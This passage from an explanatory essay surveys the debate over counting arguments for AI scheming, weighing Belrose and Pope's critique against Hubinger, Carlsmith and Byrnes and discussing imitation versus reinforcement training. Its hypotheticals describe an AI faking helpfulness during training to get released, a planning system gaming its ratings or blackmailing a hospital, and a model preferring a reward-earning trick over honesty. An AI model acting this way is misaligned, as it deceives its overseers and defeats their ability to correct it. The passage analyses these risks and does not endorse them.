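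Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticise this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They point out that a similar argument would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. There are 100 million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999, and a rule could assign each pair any of 19,999 sums. The number of possible rules is therefore 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. Training on 992 correct examples eliminates some of these rules, but nearly all of those left give wrong answers to other problems. If training picked a remaining rule at random, the network would fail on new problems, but networks trained on this task learn to solve them.

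Networks that fail on new examples exist, so their absence can't explain why ordinary training finds networks that succeed. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to get the training examples right and others wrong. These networks did no better than chance on new examples, although they were often similar to the ones that ordinary training finds. In one comparison, ordinary training avoided many such networks and found a network that was right 98.5% of the time.

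Counting also gives different answers depending on what one counts. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which involves an equal-sided triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and a random straight line from one point on the edge to another. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you choose its end points at random, 1/2 if you choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random inside the circle. The answer depends on what "random" means, just as the share of minds that are friendly depends on how we describe minds.

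One reply to Belrose and Pope is that they count the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, counts the programs that would produce each kind of behaviour, and many programs can carry out the same simple rule. Suppose 100 bits of a machine's memory start out random and determine its goal. If wanting knowledge takes 30 bits to specify, the other 70 can be anything, so 2⁷⁰ settings produce that goal. If wanting to help people takes 50 bits, only 2⁵⁰ settings produce it, which makes it 2²⁰, or about a million, times less likely. By the same count, more programs carry out simple rules for addition than complicated ones, which fits what the networks learned.

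Training can reverse this ranking. Suppose that developers test the machine on tasks where seeking knowledge often conflicts with helping, and keep only the settings that help. If a machine with the goal of helping passes each task 90% of the time, and one with the goal of gaining knowledge passes 45%, each task doubles the relative weight of the helpful goal. The two goals are about equally likely after 20 tasks, and the helpful goal is about 1,000 times as likely after 30.

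Results from CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run past the coin, suggest that a little variety in training can have a large effect. When the coin was moved in only a couple of per cent of the training levels, the agent learned the intended goal, even though countless strange goals would also have fitted those levels.

A machine that realises it is in training could defeat this method. If it wants knowledge and expects the developers to release it only if it is helpful, it will pass each task as often as a machine that really wants to help. Adding more tasks then won't change the ranking. A reply to the essay, apparently by Byrnes, makes this point, but says that agents like the one in CoinRun can't scheme like this and that scheming probably isn't a good description of today's language models. It also notes that deception takes extra computation, because a deceiver must track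 both the truth and its story. That is some evidence against schemers, though perhaps very little.

Carlsmith agrees that his argument isn't rigorous, but thinks it deserves some weight while we know so little about which goals training favours. In his example, a man called Bob ate out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing else about Bob, it would be strange to feel sure that he didn't eat Chinese food. If we then learned that he had once played golf, even though the town had far more cinemas than golf courses, that would be weak evidence about his taste in food. Similarly, the fact that networks can learn addition is evidence about their goals only if the same tendencies in training affect both.

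Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI's goal is a separate part that controls everything it does. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for several plans for an operation and picks the one that another program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They think it might exploit mistakes in the ratings, perhaps by telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, but they don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, however many plans it compares. However, this system only chooses among plans that another model suggests. Carlsmith points out that people sometimes act on explicit goals, such as when someone buys a plane ticket because she wants to go to New York. An AI that plans in that way might pursue its goal much more consistently.

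They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting can't justify such a low figure, because showing that an argument for scheming is bad doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. They also offer some direct evidence against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape. This is a reason to doubt that ordinary training produces schemers, but they discuss it only briefly.

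*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes a more moderate position. In the comments, its writer accepts that counting gives some evidence, but says this evidence gets weaker as the things counted get further from how developers actually train AIs. The writer adds that perhaps only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as clever as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Nobody knows whether it would be as easy to devise training that reliably produces machines that don't kill us.

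### Imitation and reinforcement

Developers decide how to train their machines, and they want machines that people will pay for. This should rule out many possible goals, such as counting sand, because nobody will buy an AI that pursues them instead of doing useful work. But commercial pressure works against a goal only if it makes the machine less useful, and a trading program whose only goal was profit might sell very well.

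Developers also choose how much a machine learns by imitating people and how much from rewards. Byrnes thinks language models often follow instructions sensibly because they learned by imitation. If someone asks a model to stop a program from wasting memory, for example, it usually won't just delete the program. But in a 2025 post, *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that a system that mainly imitates people can't work things out far beyond what people already know. If so, developers who want more capable machines will have to rely more on rewards and will lose some of the safety that imitation provides. His claim is only about systems that mainly imitate, so a model that learned to surpass people through reinforcement would not refute it.

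Most language models learn from both. A common method rewards a model for good answers but penalises it for moving too far from what it would have written before. Belrose and Pope compare this to updating a belief, where the original model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. With the best balance between reward and penalty, the odds of one answer over another are

new odds = old odds × e^(d/β)

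where d is how much more reward the first answer earns, and β is the strength of the penalty.

A model trained on human writing might be a million times more likely to give a customer an honest answer than to use a certain trick, even if the trick earns 5 more points of reward. The effect of reinforcement then depends on β, which sets how closely the model is kept to its earlier behaviour. If β is 1, reinforcement multiplies the odds of the trick by e⁵, or about 148, and the honest answer is still more than 6,000 times as likely as the trick. If β is 0.25, reinforcement multiplies the odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the trick becomes 485 times as likely as the honest answer. The human writing and the rewards are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the developers' choice of β.

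Belrose and Pope go further and describe even ordinary reinforcement learning as a form of imitation, in which the learner copies actions that turned out better than expected. This blurs Byrnes's distinction between the two kinds of training, but his worry remains. A learner that starts from nothing copies its own successful actions, not a person's, so we have no reason to expect it to pick up human goals.

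Byrnes also thinks that early training matters less for a machine that keeps learning after its release. Parents can influence a child who lives at home, but the child may change a lot after years in a distant city. He recommends assuming, as a starting point, that a machine's lasting habits will depend on its reward function and the real world, and mostly forgetting about its "childhood environment". This may go too far, since many adults keep the religion they grew up with even when few of their neighbours share it. But a reward function that operates for the machine's whole life can gradually undo its early training.

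For this reason, Byrnes called in 2025 for a field of "reward function design". He complains that researchers have always cared more about how to maximise rewards than about what the rewards should be. The few existing ideas include curiosity, extra rewards for partial progress, and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to infer what someone wants from their behaviour. With this last method, designers would not have to write down human values themselves, but behaviour can be hard to interpret. A man who loses at poker every Friday might want to win, enjoy the company or be unable to stop, and a machine watching him needs further assumptions to tell which.
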